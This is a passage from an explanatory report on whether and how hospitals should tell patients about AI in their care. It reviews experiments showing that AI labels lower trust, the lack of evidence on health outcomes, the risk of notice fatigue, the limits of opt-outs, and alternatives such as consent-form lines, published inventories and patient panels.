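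Park also found that people rated the AI facts no lower when the tool was in common use or outperformed radiologists. Under the reasonable-patient standard, this is a reason to doubt some legal scholars' prediction that the duty to disclose will fade as tools become ordinary. It is also unclear whether familiarity is making Americans more comfortable with AI. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that 42 percent of 1,007 people polled in January 2026 were open to AI in their care, down from 52 percent in 2024.

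If the man whose surgeon recommended a prostate operation on an AI system's advice brought this research to court, Park's ratings would help him show that the AI's role was material, because he needn't prove that most patients would have refused the operation. Causation would be harder to show, because it depends on what patients would have chosen, and the evidence on that has a large gap. Robertson and colleagues measured the choice of a clinic, Chen and Cui the choice of a doctor, and Bracic and colleagues the choice of a visit. None of these experiments tested whether patients become less likely to accept a treatment when they learn that AI contributed to the recommendation.

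That gap matters less if the court treats facts about the doctor as material, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *Kokemoor*. The man could then argue that he would have gone to another surgeon. The gap also matters less for autonomous eye screening, where the patient is choosing whether to accept the AI.

Surveys may also overstate how much knowing about AI would change patients' choices. Patients refused AI scribes far less often in actual visits at Kaiser Permanente than in the New York survey, though the patients and the notices differed. Robertson and colleagues suspect that real patients would follow their doctor's lead even more than their respondents did. A hospital could test this by telling a randomly selected group of patients about an AI tool before they decide on treatment, giving all patients a real alternative, and comparing the choices of those who were told with the choices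 of those who weren't.

### From a wish to a duty

Platt and colleagues conclude from their survey that the question is no longer whether to notify patients "but when and how." A majority's wish to be notified doesn't by itself settle whether patients should be. Hatherley's example of patients who would refuse a gay doctor shows that some preferences shouldn't count, and a court applying the reasonable-patient standard may likewise ask whether the preference is reasonable. A legislature has more freedom because it can require notice without finding that notice would change anyone's treatment, much as it can require food labels that many shoppers ignore.

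Patients' wish to be told should carry more weight when it is easy to honor. Telling a man that software marked his X-ray takes one sentence, which he can ignore if he doesn't care, and Pew's 81 percent seems reason enough to do it. Asking his permission for each tool would take far more time, and offering him care without AI might take staff and equipment from other patients. Pew's figure can't justify either of these, because Pew didn't ask respondents whether they would accept a longer wait.

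## Whether disclosure changes trust or health outcomes

Patients say they want to be told when AI is used in their care, but in most experiments people who are told trust the doctor or the advice somewhat less. If patients then ignore good advice or stop coming to appointments, disclosure could harm them. Researchers have often measured the loss of trust but have done little research on what patients do afterward or how their health changes.

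Many of these studies report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary. A d of 0.3, common in these studies, is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard about AI would give the lower rating about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if hearing about it made no difference.

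### The same advice under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which all participants read the same four exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (an anxiety disorder). ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited and checked them. One group was told that a physician had written the answers, another that AI had, and a third, correctly, that a physician and AI had worked together.

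In the first experiment, 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities rated the advice as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) when the label named a physician than when it named AI. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, showed the same pattern. These participants also rated how willing they would be to follow the advice, and they were less willing whenever the label mentioned AI (d of at least 0.31).

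In the first experiment, people rated advice attributed to a physician and AI ("human + AI") no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. That is discouraging for hospitals that hope a line about human review will reassure patients. But the label left unclear who made the decisions, and Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted the combination much more when they were assured that humans would keep making them.

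At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19 percent saved it when the advice was attributed to a physician, 19 percent when it was attributed to AI and 23 percent when it was attributed to both. Neither AI label differed significantly from the physician label. This was the only measure of what participants did rather than what they said. Saving the link may reflect curiosity more than trust, but the result is a reason not to assume that lower ratings lead to different behavior.

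### Advertisements for a family doctor

The same three researchers next tested what people think of doctors who use AI. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, they showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors in January 2025. One version didn't mention AI. The others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

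| What the advertisement said | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, with d between 0.16 and 0.41. The effects did not differ significantly among the three uses of AI. If people were judging risk, AI that handles paperwork would be expected to lower ratings less, since it doesn't make a doctor worse at treating patients. They may have been reacting to the word "AI", or to a doctor who chose to advertise it. A line in a radiology report would make AI much less prominent, and patients reading it would usually know more about their doctor than an advertisement can tell them.

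### True and false labels on health information

Like the Duke message experiment, a survey by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the words from the effect of the label. Each of 142 people read six answers to health questions. Some participants read answers by health professionals, and the others read answers by GPT-4 of similar length. Whoever had really written them, three of the six carried the label "AI" and three the label "human professional". Participants then rated their trust in each answer on a 13-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5:

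| Who wrote the answer | Labeled as human | Labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.22 points on average, while GPT-4's text raised it by only 0.08. Correctly labeled AI answers were therefore trusted less than correctly labeled answers from professionals. At Duke, the AI's text raised satisfaction by more than the AI label lowered it. One possible reason for the difference is that Duke's AI replies were longer and more detailed than the doctors', whereas Sun and colleagues kept the lengths similar. The Duke study also measured satisfaction, while Sun and colleagues measured trust.

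Whether a question was general or concerned symptoms or treatment made no significant difference. About nine in ten participants were under 35, so the results may not hold for the older people who use most health care. Sun and colleagues also ran a laboratory study with 40 people, which supported the survey's findings. Participants' eye movements, heart rhythms and skin temperature varied with the label, which suggests that the label affected how they read as well as how they answered a questionnaire. But these signals can reflect effort or stress as easily as distrust.

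### Watching an expert use AI

A label tells people that AI was involved without showing what it did. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) let people watch. They asked 166 participants to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, and showed them a simulated video of the procedure. At two points someone or something had to check the scan. Participants saw one of three arrangements:

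- the technician consulted a reference book;
- the technician asked an AI system;
- an AI system watched throughout and spoke up by itself.

In half of the videos the technician made a mistake at both points and then corrected it. The AI was always right, and every scan ended well.

Participants rated the technician's expertise highest, at an average of 5.71, when an AI system checked his work automatically and continuously. Ratings averaged 4.99 when he asked the AI and 4.61 when he used the book, a difference too small to be reliable. Participants therefore thought no less of a technician who consulted AI than of one who looked something up, which gives some support to Hatherley's comparison of AI with a textbook.

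This result seems to contradict the experiments with labels, but participants here could see what the AI contributed and that it was correct. They also compared AI with a book, and a technician who consults a book twice in one scan may look unsure of himself. The study therefore doesn't show that people would prefer a technician who uses AI to one who works smoothly without help.

Kim and colleagues then compared these results with data from 157 people who had used a simulated academic advising service, where a mistake matters less. People rated the advisers' expertise similarly in all three arrangements, between 5.67 and 5.87. Higher stakes may make people care more about AI's role in the work, but the format may also explain the difference, because the advising study was interactive and the medical one was a video. In both settings, people rated experts lower after a mistake, even if AI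 had caught it.

### Thirteen experiments outside medicine

The largest body of evidence on disclosure is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on trust in people such as professors, analysts, managers and artists, and in organizations such as investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. A university news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), puts the number of participants at more than 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned of AI grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less when the designer disclosed it.

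Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way, and not only to distrust of the software. Students expect a professor to read their work, so a professor who has software grade it seems to be breaking the rules of the role, however accurate the grades are. Glessmer (2025), an academic blogger, quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted a human who disclosed using AI even less than an AI system doing the same task alone.

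*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, divides legitimacy into three perceptions: that a person works in a typical way, is committed to the job, and is sincere. Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director fired a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. They trusted him less than the other half did (an average of 2.38 versus 2.81, d = 0.46) and rated him less typical, less committed and less sincere.

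The statistics fit a sequence in which people first notice the unusual practice and then question the person's effort and sincerity. But the researchers randomized only the disclosure, so the order of the later steps is less certain than the loss of trust. Using ChatGPT to fire someone also seems callous in a way that using software to measure a lung nodule doesn't.

The explanation is still useful for medicine because it predicts which disclosures will reduce trust most. Patients expect a doctor to think about their case and to mean what she writes. If the explanation is right, they would mind an AI-drafted message of sympathy more than software that marks an X-ray. It also implies that disclosure will reduce trust less as patients come to see AI as a normal part of a doctor's work. Schilke and Reimann raise that possibility but have not tested it over time.

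A small study of news readers suggests that the amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed disclosures described what AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust and willingness to subscribe. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure.

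Both kinds of disclosure also made readers more likely to check an article's source, and the detailed kind had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, although it reduced their trust. Readers may want disclosure because it helps them decide how far to trust an article.

### Strangers, invented cases and single labels

The people in these experiments had no history with the doctor or technician they judged, unlike the man with pneumonia, who has met his doctor and knows whether her earlier advice worked. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, heart patients generally said their opinion of their own provider wouldn't change if the provider used AI. Patients with long relationships relied on what they already knew about the provider. Some patients saw AI as a sign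 that a doctor was keeping up with new technology.

People can be wrong about how they would react, so these comments don't refute the experiments. But one new fact would plausibly change a patient's opinion less when the patient already knows a great deal. The experiments probably apply best to a first visit, an emergency department or an online service, where the patient has little other information.

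Invented cases also leave out most of what determines whether people accept advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, participants found advice more credible when it came from a nurse than when it came from AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. A patient in pain has stronger reasons to accept or reject a recommendation than a survey participant does, so the label may matter less to the patient.

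Finally, almost all the experiments measured the reaction to a single disclosure within minutes. A patient who sees the same disclosure under twenty accurate messages might stop minding it, or might become warier after one bad message. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* reports interviews about heart care in which many participants thought openness about AI was essential for maintaining trust. They can be right even if the first disclosure lowers trust, because patients judge a doctor's honesty over years.

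### Telling patients or being found out

The 13 experiments also suggest that not disclosing AI use is risky. People trusted someone least when a third party revealed the use of AI, for example after running a text through an AI detector. Trust fell less when the person disclosed it themselves.

How much this favors disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose telling patients lowers their trust in a doctor by one unit and being found out lowers it by two. Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of being found out is below one half. Patients can sometimes discover an AI scribe, as Jose Saucedo did when he read his notes, but they will seldom discover software that reordered a radiologist's list. A doctor who cared only about being trusted would therefore keep quiet about the tools patients are least likely to discover, some of which affect care most.

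The risk of not telling patients is different for a hospital, because one news story can reveal its undisclosed use of AI to every patient at once. This is a real risk for a large health system that uses the same tool thousands of times a day. However, none of the medical experiments described here compared a doctor who told patients about using AI with one whose use came out later, so it is unknown how much more trust is lost in medicine when patients find out afterward.

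People can also suspect AI when nothing has been disclosed. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed at about chance level whether an expert or AI had written psychological advice, yet they gave higher ratings to the texts they believed an expert had written. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found much the same when 69 readers with expertise in machine learning judged research summaries. If patients also guess badly, a doctor who writes her own messages may lose trust over AI she never used. Reliable AI notices would help her, because patients could tell that she wrote any message without one.

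### What happens to patients afterward

No known published study has told some real patients about AI but not others, then compared the two groups' attendance, adherence to treatment, refusals, complaints or health. Figures such as Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate for its AI scribe come from real care but have no comparison group.

*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) says that older risk calculators have had mixed effects on whether patients follow treatment recommendations, and that the effect of AI tools is still unclear. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on a review of language models in health communication, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. It calls for trials that record whether patients understand advice, follow it, ask further questions or seek confirmation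 elsewhere, and how they fare.

Without such trials, the case that disclosure harms health rests on indirect evidence. The ratings of family doctors show that mentioning AI lowers trust, and according to the article that reports them, trust is closely linked to treatment outcomes. But those outcomes are subjective, based on how well patients feel they are doing. Causation may also run the other way, since patients who recover have a reason to trust their doctors.

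A rough calculation shows how little disclosure could affect health by lowering trust. Suppose that losing one standard deviation of trust worsened patients' health by 0.2 standard deviations. A notice that lowered trust by 0.3 standard deviations would then worsen health by 0.06 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 4,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The 0.2 is only an assumption, and even if the average effect is small, a few patients might refuse vital care. Still, a drop in trust on a five-point scale is not in itself evidence of physical harm.

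Hospitals could get better evidence cheaply. A hospital that plans to add an AI disclosure to its portal messages could introduce it first in randomly chosen clinics, then compare those clinics with the rest on how many patients filled their prescriptions, kept their appointments or wrote back with questions. The hospital already records prescriptions and appointments, so patients would not have to fill in a survey.

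### When patients should trust less

Lower trust is bad for a patient only if the higher trust was deserved. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, call trust calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. A patient who assumes the eye-screening program IDx-DR never misses anything should trust it less once he hears its error rate, and may then pay attention to changes in his sight. But the man with pneumonia loses trust he should have kept if he stops his tablets early because the correct advice to finish them carried an AI label.

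The labeling experiments mostly can't show whether lower ratings come from prejudice against AI or from a reasonable judgment about quality. Reis and colleagues gave everyone the same physician-checked advice, so a lower rating couldn't reflect any flaw in it. But participants couldn't check the medicine themselves, and without a better clue to quality, it is reasonable to consider who wrote the advice. The ratings of family doctors are harder to defend, because people thought a doctor less competent for using AI in administration.

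People can also trust AI-generated medical answers too much, as research cited by Sun and colleagues found. In their own survey, average trust was highest for GPT-4's answers falsely credited to a human professional, so a hospital that wanted only to maximize trust would have a reason to mislabel AI answers. However, the difference in trust between these answers and professionals' own answers was not significant.

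People do seem to adjust their trust when they can see or learn how well a person or an AI performs. Participants in the ultrasound study trusted the technician less after he made mistakes, while their trust in the AI, which had made none, didn't change significantly. In Zhu and colleagues' study of a smartwatch app, facts about the app's performance, approval and oversight made patients more willing to accept it, more trusting of its results and more confident that they knew enough to decide.

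A trial of disclosure should therefore measure more than average trust. Researchers could vary the accuracy of an AI tool's advice and test whether telling patients about the tool makes them more likely to follow good advice and question bad advice. A notice that lowered trust in good and bad advice equally would have failed, but one that led the man with pneumonia to ask about his swollen calf after a reply had ignored it would have worked, even if he rated his doctor slightly lower.

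### Whether lost trust could justify silence

Some doctors already don't disclose AI use to patients, in order to protect trust. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted to avoid telling patients that AI had helped with a medical decision, because doing so might advertise that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". All the physicians in the study said that keeping patients' trust was important for preventing worse outcomes.

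The worry about outcomes is serious, because a patient who distrusts a sound recommendation may come to harm. But the physician's remark is mostly about doctors' standing. If patients overestimate the doctor's role in a decision, the doctor benefits from their mistake and has a weak case for saying that withholding the information protects them.

The surgeon in *Canterbury* had a similar worry, but the court did not accept that doctors may stay silent merely because a patient who was told might decline treatment. The same reasoning applies to AI at least ethically, whether or not the law treats AI's role as material. Anyone who wants to keep patients uninformed for their own good should have to show that notices lead patients to turn down care that would help them and that better wording wouldn't prevent this, but no known study shows either.

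The evidence justifies care over the wording and timing of disclosure. A doctor who says only "AI looked at your scan" may lead the patient to assume the worst. She could add what the software did, how well it performs and what she concluded herself. This may not fully prevent a loss of trust, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people who disclosed using AI said that a human had reviewed its work. In an emergency, she can delay disclosure until the patient is stable.

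Disclosure can also unfairly disadvantage honest clinics, which may lose patients to clinics that use the same software without saying so. Schilke and Reimann make a similar point about organizations and argue that a duty to disclose must be firmly enforced, or it will put those who comply at a disadvantage. Their experiments found a loss of trust even when disclosure was mandatory, so a law wouldn't prevent that loss, but it would stop clinics from gaining patients by keeping quiet.

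## Whether notices inform patients or tire them

A law that made every clinic disclose its AI would also produce a great many notices. This could cause disclosure fatigue, in which people pay less attention to notices because there are too many of them. Sick people have little attention to spare. As AI becomes part of most care, patients may learn that most notices require nothing of them, stop reading, and miss one they need. TechRound, summarizing the case against routine disclosure, warns of this effect on high-stakes diagnoses.

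Two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider, reviewed research on loans, contracts, police warnings and medical consent in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), and concluded that laws requiring standard disclosures regularly fail to improve people's decisions. Their 2015 essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, distinguishes overload, where one disclosure contains too much, from accumulation, where people face too many disclosures, however good each one is. For example, a mortgage form redesigned by a US agency did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers signing a real mortgage receive it as one of at least 50 forms.

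### Counting the notices in one hospital stay

Suppose the man with pneumonia spends five days in the hospital and has two X-rays, two ECGs and a CT scan. The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. Its last column leaves out paperwork, scheduling, software that only changes the order of work, and ECG readings that a doctor can easily check.

| AI tool | Notice for every use | One notice per tool | Notice for significant use |
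|---|---|---|---|
| Software that marks X-rays | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Software that reorders the CT list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Software that reads the CT first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic ECG readings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sepsis alert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antibiotic recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafts of doctors' notes | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summaries for nurses changing shift | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Daily forecast of his discharge date | 5 | 1 | 0 |
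| Billing codes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheduling of his follow-up visit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **11** | **4** |

The sepsis alert counts only once, although a program that checked his record every 15 minutes would run 480 times in five days. People will disagree about the last column. A stricter committee might add the CT list and the nurses' summaries, but the total would still be only six notices.

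Suppose the patient most needs the notice about the sepsis alert, because it includes instructions to call a nurse if he feels worse. If he reads up to five notices, chosen at random, he has a 16 percent chance of reading that one when he receives 31 and a 45 percent chance when he receives 11. If he receives only four, he reads them all.

A hospital could instead combine all the notices into one document. Italy's law might allow this, because it covers every use of AI but doesn't specify what form notices must take. The man would then have one long document with too much to take in at once, instead of 31 short ones that pile up.

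### What patients read and remember

Many patients sign consent forms without reading them thoroughly. Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues (2019), in *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?*, interviewed 560 people after surgery at nine Italian hospitals. All 473 who remembered receiving a form had signed it or had a relative sign for them. Only 52 percent said they had read it thoroughly, and 35 percent had not wanted to. The timing probably contributed, since 41 percent got the form within hours of the operation or immediately before it.

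In other studies, the share of patients who read consent forms, or want to, varies widely. In *Readability and Comprehension of Anesthesia Informed Consent Forms*, 56 percent of 330 Spanish patients wanted to read the form and answer questions about it. In *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent*, only nine of 298 women who had surgery at an Ethiopian hospital had read theirs. These forms described operations the patients were about to have, so a notice about software would probably interest them less.

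Patients also forget much of what they hear. Huttner, von Dach and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent*, followed up people who had agreed to an antibiotic trial in Geneva, for themselves or a relative. Staff had spent an average of 24 minutes explaining the trial. Thirty days later, 68 percent of the 231 people asked knew that they or their relative had joined the trial, 28 percent remembered its purpose and 8 percent remembered its risks. The patients were mostly very old and had been seriously ill, but the relatives did little better. Longer explanations were not associated with better recall.

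How informed people feel is a poor guide to how much they understand. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of what participants in medical trials understood. In one study from Argentina, about 84 percent of participants said they had read the whole form and 51 percent rated their knowledge as high, but only 14 percent showed a high level of knowledge when tested.

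One study described by Ben-Shahar and Schneider is especially relevant to AI because it concerned a hidden influence on doctors. Researchers told patients by mail and then by phone how their health plans paid their doctors, repeating the information and quizzing them. The patients learned a good deal, but most still got no more than half the questions right.

That is strong evidence against expecting a form to teach patients how an AI system works, but weaker evidence against a one-sentence notice under an X-ray report, which takes much less effort to understand. Patients may also use a notice on the day they read it, even if they forget it within a month. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves find food labels relatively successful, though they question how much of the change in Americans' diets the labels caused. Food labels are short, and shoppers see them when choosing what to buy.

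*TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book that grew out of their argument, accepts many of the book's criticisms of disclosure but objects to a general presumption against it. The review recommends testing which disclosures work. Another essay in The Regulatory Review replies that useless disclosures are a symptom of weak regulation, which lets companies disclose a problem instead of fixing it. Hatherley similarly worries that hospitals might warn patients about a bad AI tool and go on using it.

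### Where researchers have measured fatigue

To show that notices tire patients, researchers would have to find that patients pay less attention as they receive more notices, and the studies of consent forms mostly didn't look for this. Low readership alone doesn't show fatigue, because patients may ignore even the first form they see.

The closest evidence on whether notices tire patients comes from a trial of 102 people awaiting keyhole surgery at a Polish hospital (Kisielewska, Kościołek and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of video-based incentive on patient willingness*). Among those who received the usual form, 11 of the 15 who had never had surgery said they read all of it, compared with 7 of the 38 who had. Fatigue could explain that gap, but so could experience, since people who have had an operation may feel they know what the form contains. The patients who read it all were also more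 anxious.

The same trial suggests that hospitals can get more patients to read the form. Of the patients shown a two-minute video about why it matters, 84 percent said they had read all of it, compared with 34 percent of those not shown the video. The researchers assigned patients by alternating weeks. They also relied on patients' own reports, so some patients may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Showing a video before every AI notice would also take up more of patients' attention. Patients who hadn't read the form most often blamed its length (30 of 92 answers). The next most common reason was that they thought the doctor had already told them everything (18 answers).

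Clinicians get a similar fatigue from their own alerts. In the 2025 Texas focus groups run by Ulizio and colleagues, a physician said that everybody hates the sepsis alerts and that "you've figured out what you need to click to get past it." Patients might treat AI notices the same way, although alerts interrupt doctors far more often than notices would interrupt patients.

The most direct study of AI notices is the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Participants each rated four labels, one at a time. They found the label easy to read in 87 percent of ratings and too mentally demanding in 27 percent. Adding facts such as regulatory approval or a clinician's oversight didn't significantly increase the sense of overload. However, 78 percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers paid them to take part. The experiment also tested only whether a single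 label contains too much, so it doesn't show how patients would respond to receiving many.

Patients at Duke preferred the shortest of five AI disclosures, and Cavalier and colleagues took this as support for the idea that complicated disclosures may overwhelm people. But they measured which wording patients liked, not how much attention they paid to it. No known study has given patients a realistic number of AI notices during a hospital stay and checked which ones they noticed.

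Fatigue from AI notices is therefore still a prediction. It is plausible for a rule that produces 31 notices in five days, especially when ten of them concern nurses' summaries, but it is a poor reason to withhold four notices.

### Which tools staff can switch off

Patients who read a notice may still be unable to act on it. Yam and colleagues found that most Americans want more say over AI in their care. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, published by Becker's, concludes that hospitals should treat transparency as a question of consent. How much say a hospital can offer depends partly on how each tool works.

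Some tools are easy to leave out for one patient. A doctor can leave the AI scribe off, a patient can phone instead of using the chatbot, and a clinic can refer someone to an eye specialist instead of using autonomous screening. AI-drafted replies to portal messages are harder to leave out, because even if the doctor ignores the draft and writes her own answer, the software has already processed the patient's message. If a patient objects to that processing, the hospital has to exclude him before he writes.

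Other tools run on every patient. A sepsis program monitors all the records on a ward, and manufacturers build AI into scanners. Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist in Britain's National Health Service, told TechRound that radiologists "certainly cannot remove the AI interpretation from selected imaging tests." Radiologists often don't meet the patients and don't always know what patients told their specialists, so they may never learn that a patient has refused AI. In some cases, Shelmerdine said, staff can only tell patients that this is how the hospital works.

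A hospital could partly solve the communication problem by recording refusals where every department sees them, as it does with allergies. The radiologist could then read the man's CT before looking at the software's answer. That would keep the software from influencing her judgment, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who didn't want the software to process his scan at all.

Participants in the Texas focus groups worried that opt-outs could make standard care harder to get, partly because clinicians can't turn some models off. This is a good reason not to promise an opt-out for every tool. But a hospital that offers no opt-outs because its sepsis alert can't have one is denying patients choices it could easily give, such as declining a scribe or a chatbot. Some of these limits come from how companies designed the software, so when hospitals buy it, they could also ask for a way to exclude individual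 patients.

### What a patient can do without an opt-out

Patients can benefit from being told about AI even when they can't refuse it. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that they can still ask questions, seek a second opinion or report errors. A heart patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* gave a similar reason for wanting to know about AI that monitors a device: "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact".

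Patients can report only the errors they can see. The man could notice that a summary lists a drug he stopped taking years ago, but not that software had missed a tumor on his CT. To find that out he would need a second reading, which he may have to pay for and which would take up a specialist's time. In the smartwatch experiment, participants said they would seek a second opinion in 63 percent of ratings, though less often when the label mentioned a clinician's oversight or regulatory approval. Far fewer would probably do so in practice, but a vague notice could still lead patients to seek reassurance that a more specific one would have given them.

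Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, argues that patients need a way to correct important context, question an output and reach someone with the authority to reconsider it. Most notices provide none of this. A hospital could add it to the CT report in two sentences:

> Software helped read this scan, and a radiologist checked the result. To ask about it, report a mistake or request another reading, call the imaging department.

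The phone number helps only if the person who answers knows what the software did and can arrange the other reading. No known study has counted the questions, second opinions or error reports that AI notices produce, so this benefit, like notice fatigue, is untested.

### Alternatives to telling each patient each time

Hospitals can give one general notice at registration or before a test, as several US health systems have begun to do in their imaging consent. An early notice gives patients time to think, which participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted. One hoped to hear about AI-assisted messaging before seeing the doctor.

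General notices are weak because few people read them. American patients already get a privacy notice under HIPAA. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of major hospitals in which this notice typically ran to six pages, and most people living nearby would have had difficulty understanding it. More specific forms seem to do better. The review *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* includes a British project in which patients' understanding of two joint operations rose from just under 60 percent to just over 80 percent when they received a form about their own operation as well as the standard one. But a British trial of forms for prostate surgery found less benefit. A line about AI in the consent form for a scan therefore seems more promising than the same line in a registration packet.

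A hospital could also publish a list of its AI tools, but none is known to publish a complete one for its patients. The nearest example is the AI inventory of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals. The inventory covers the whole department, so a patient can't easily tell which tools a particular hospital uses. The FDA's list of authorized devices doesn't show where they are used either. A more useful list might include what AARP, which represents older Americans, wants in *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*, which is plain-language information about what AI does in people's care, who is accountable for the outcomes, what happens to their data, and whether they can opt out.

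Few patients would look at such a list. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that fewer than 1 percent of surveyed patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. But journalists, regulators and patient groups would read it, and could ask why a hospital had bought a poorly tested tool. Publishing performance figures is riskier. One study of published ratings found that providers became reluctant to treat the sickest patients, and hospitals might similarly choose AI tools because their figures look good.

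Plain-language labels reach patients at a more useful moment. UC San Diego Health already adds a simple one to AI-assisted messages, but the fuller labels that Zhu and colleagues tested exist only in their experiment. A label must be attached to something, such as a message, a report or an app. A sepsis alert gives the patient nothing to read, so someone would have to tell him about it or put a sign in his room.

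On a patient panel, a few people examine the tools in detail so that other patients don't have to. Duke's patient advisory committee has helped choose the wording of an AI disclosure, though such volunteers may not represent other patients. A panel can object to a tool before the hospital buys it, which no individual patient can do, but it can't tell a patient with pneumonia what happened to his own scan.

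HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* describes another option, letting each patient choose whether to hear about AI, and calls it ethically reasonable but "practically challenging". This choice would suit patients like those in Liège, who disagreed about whether they wanted to know. A hospital could ask at registration and store the answer, but patients would have to decide how much they want to hear before knowing which tools their care will involve.
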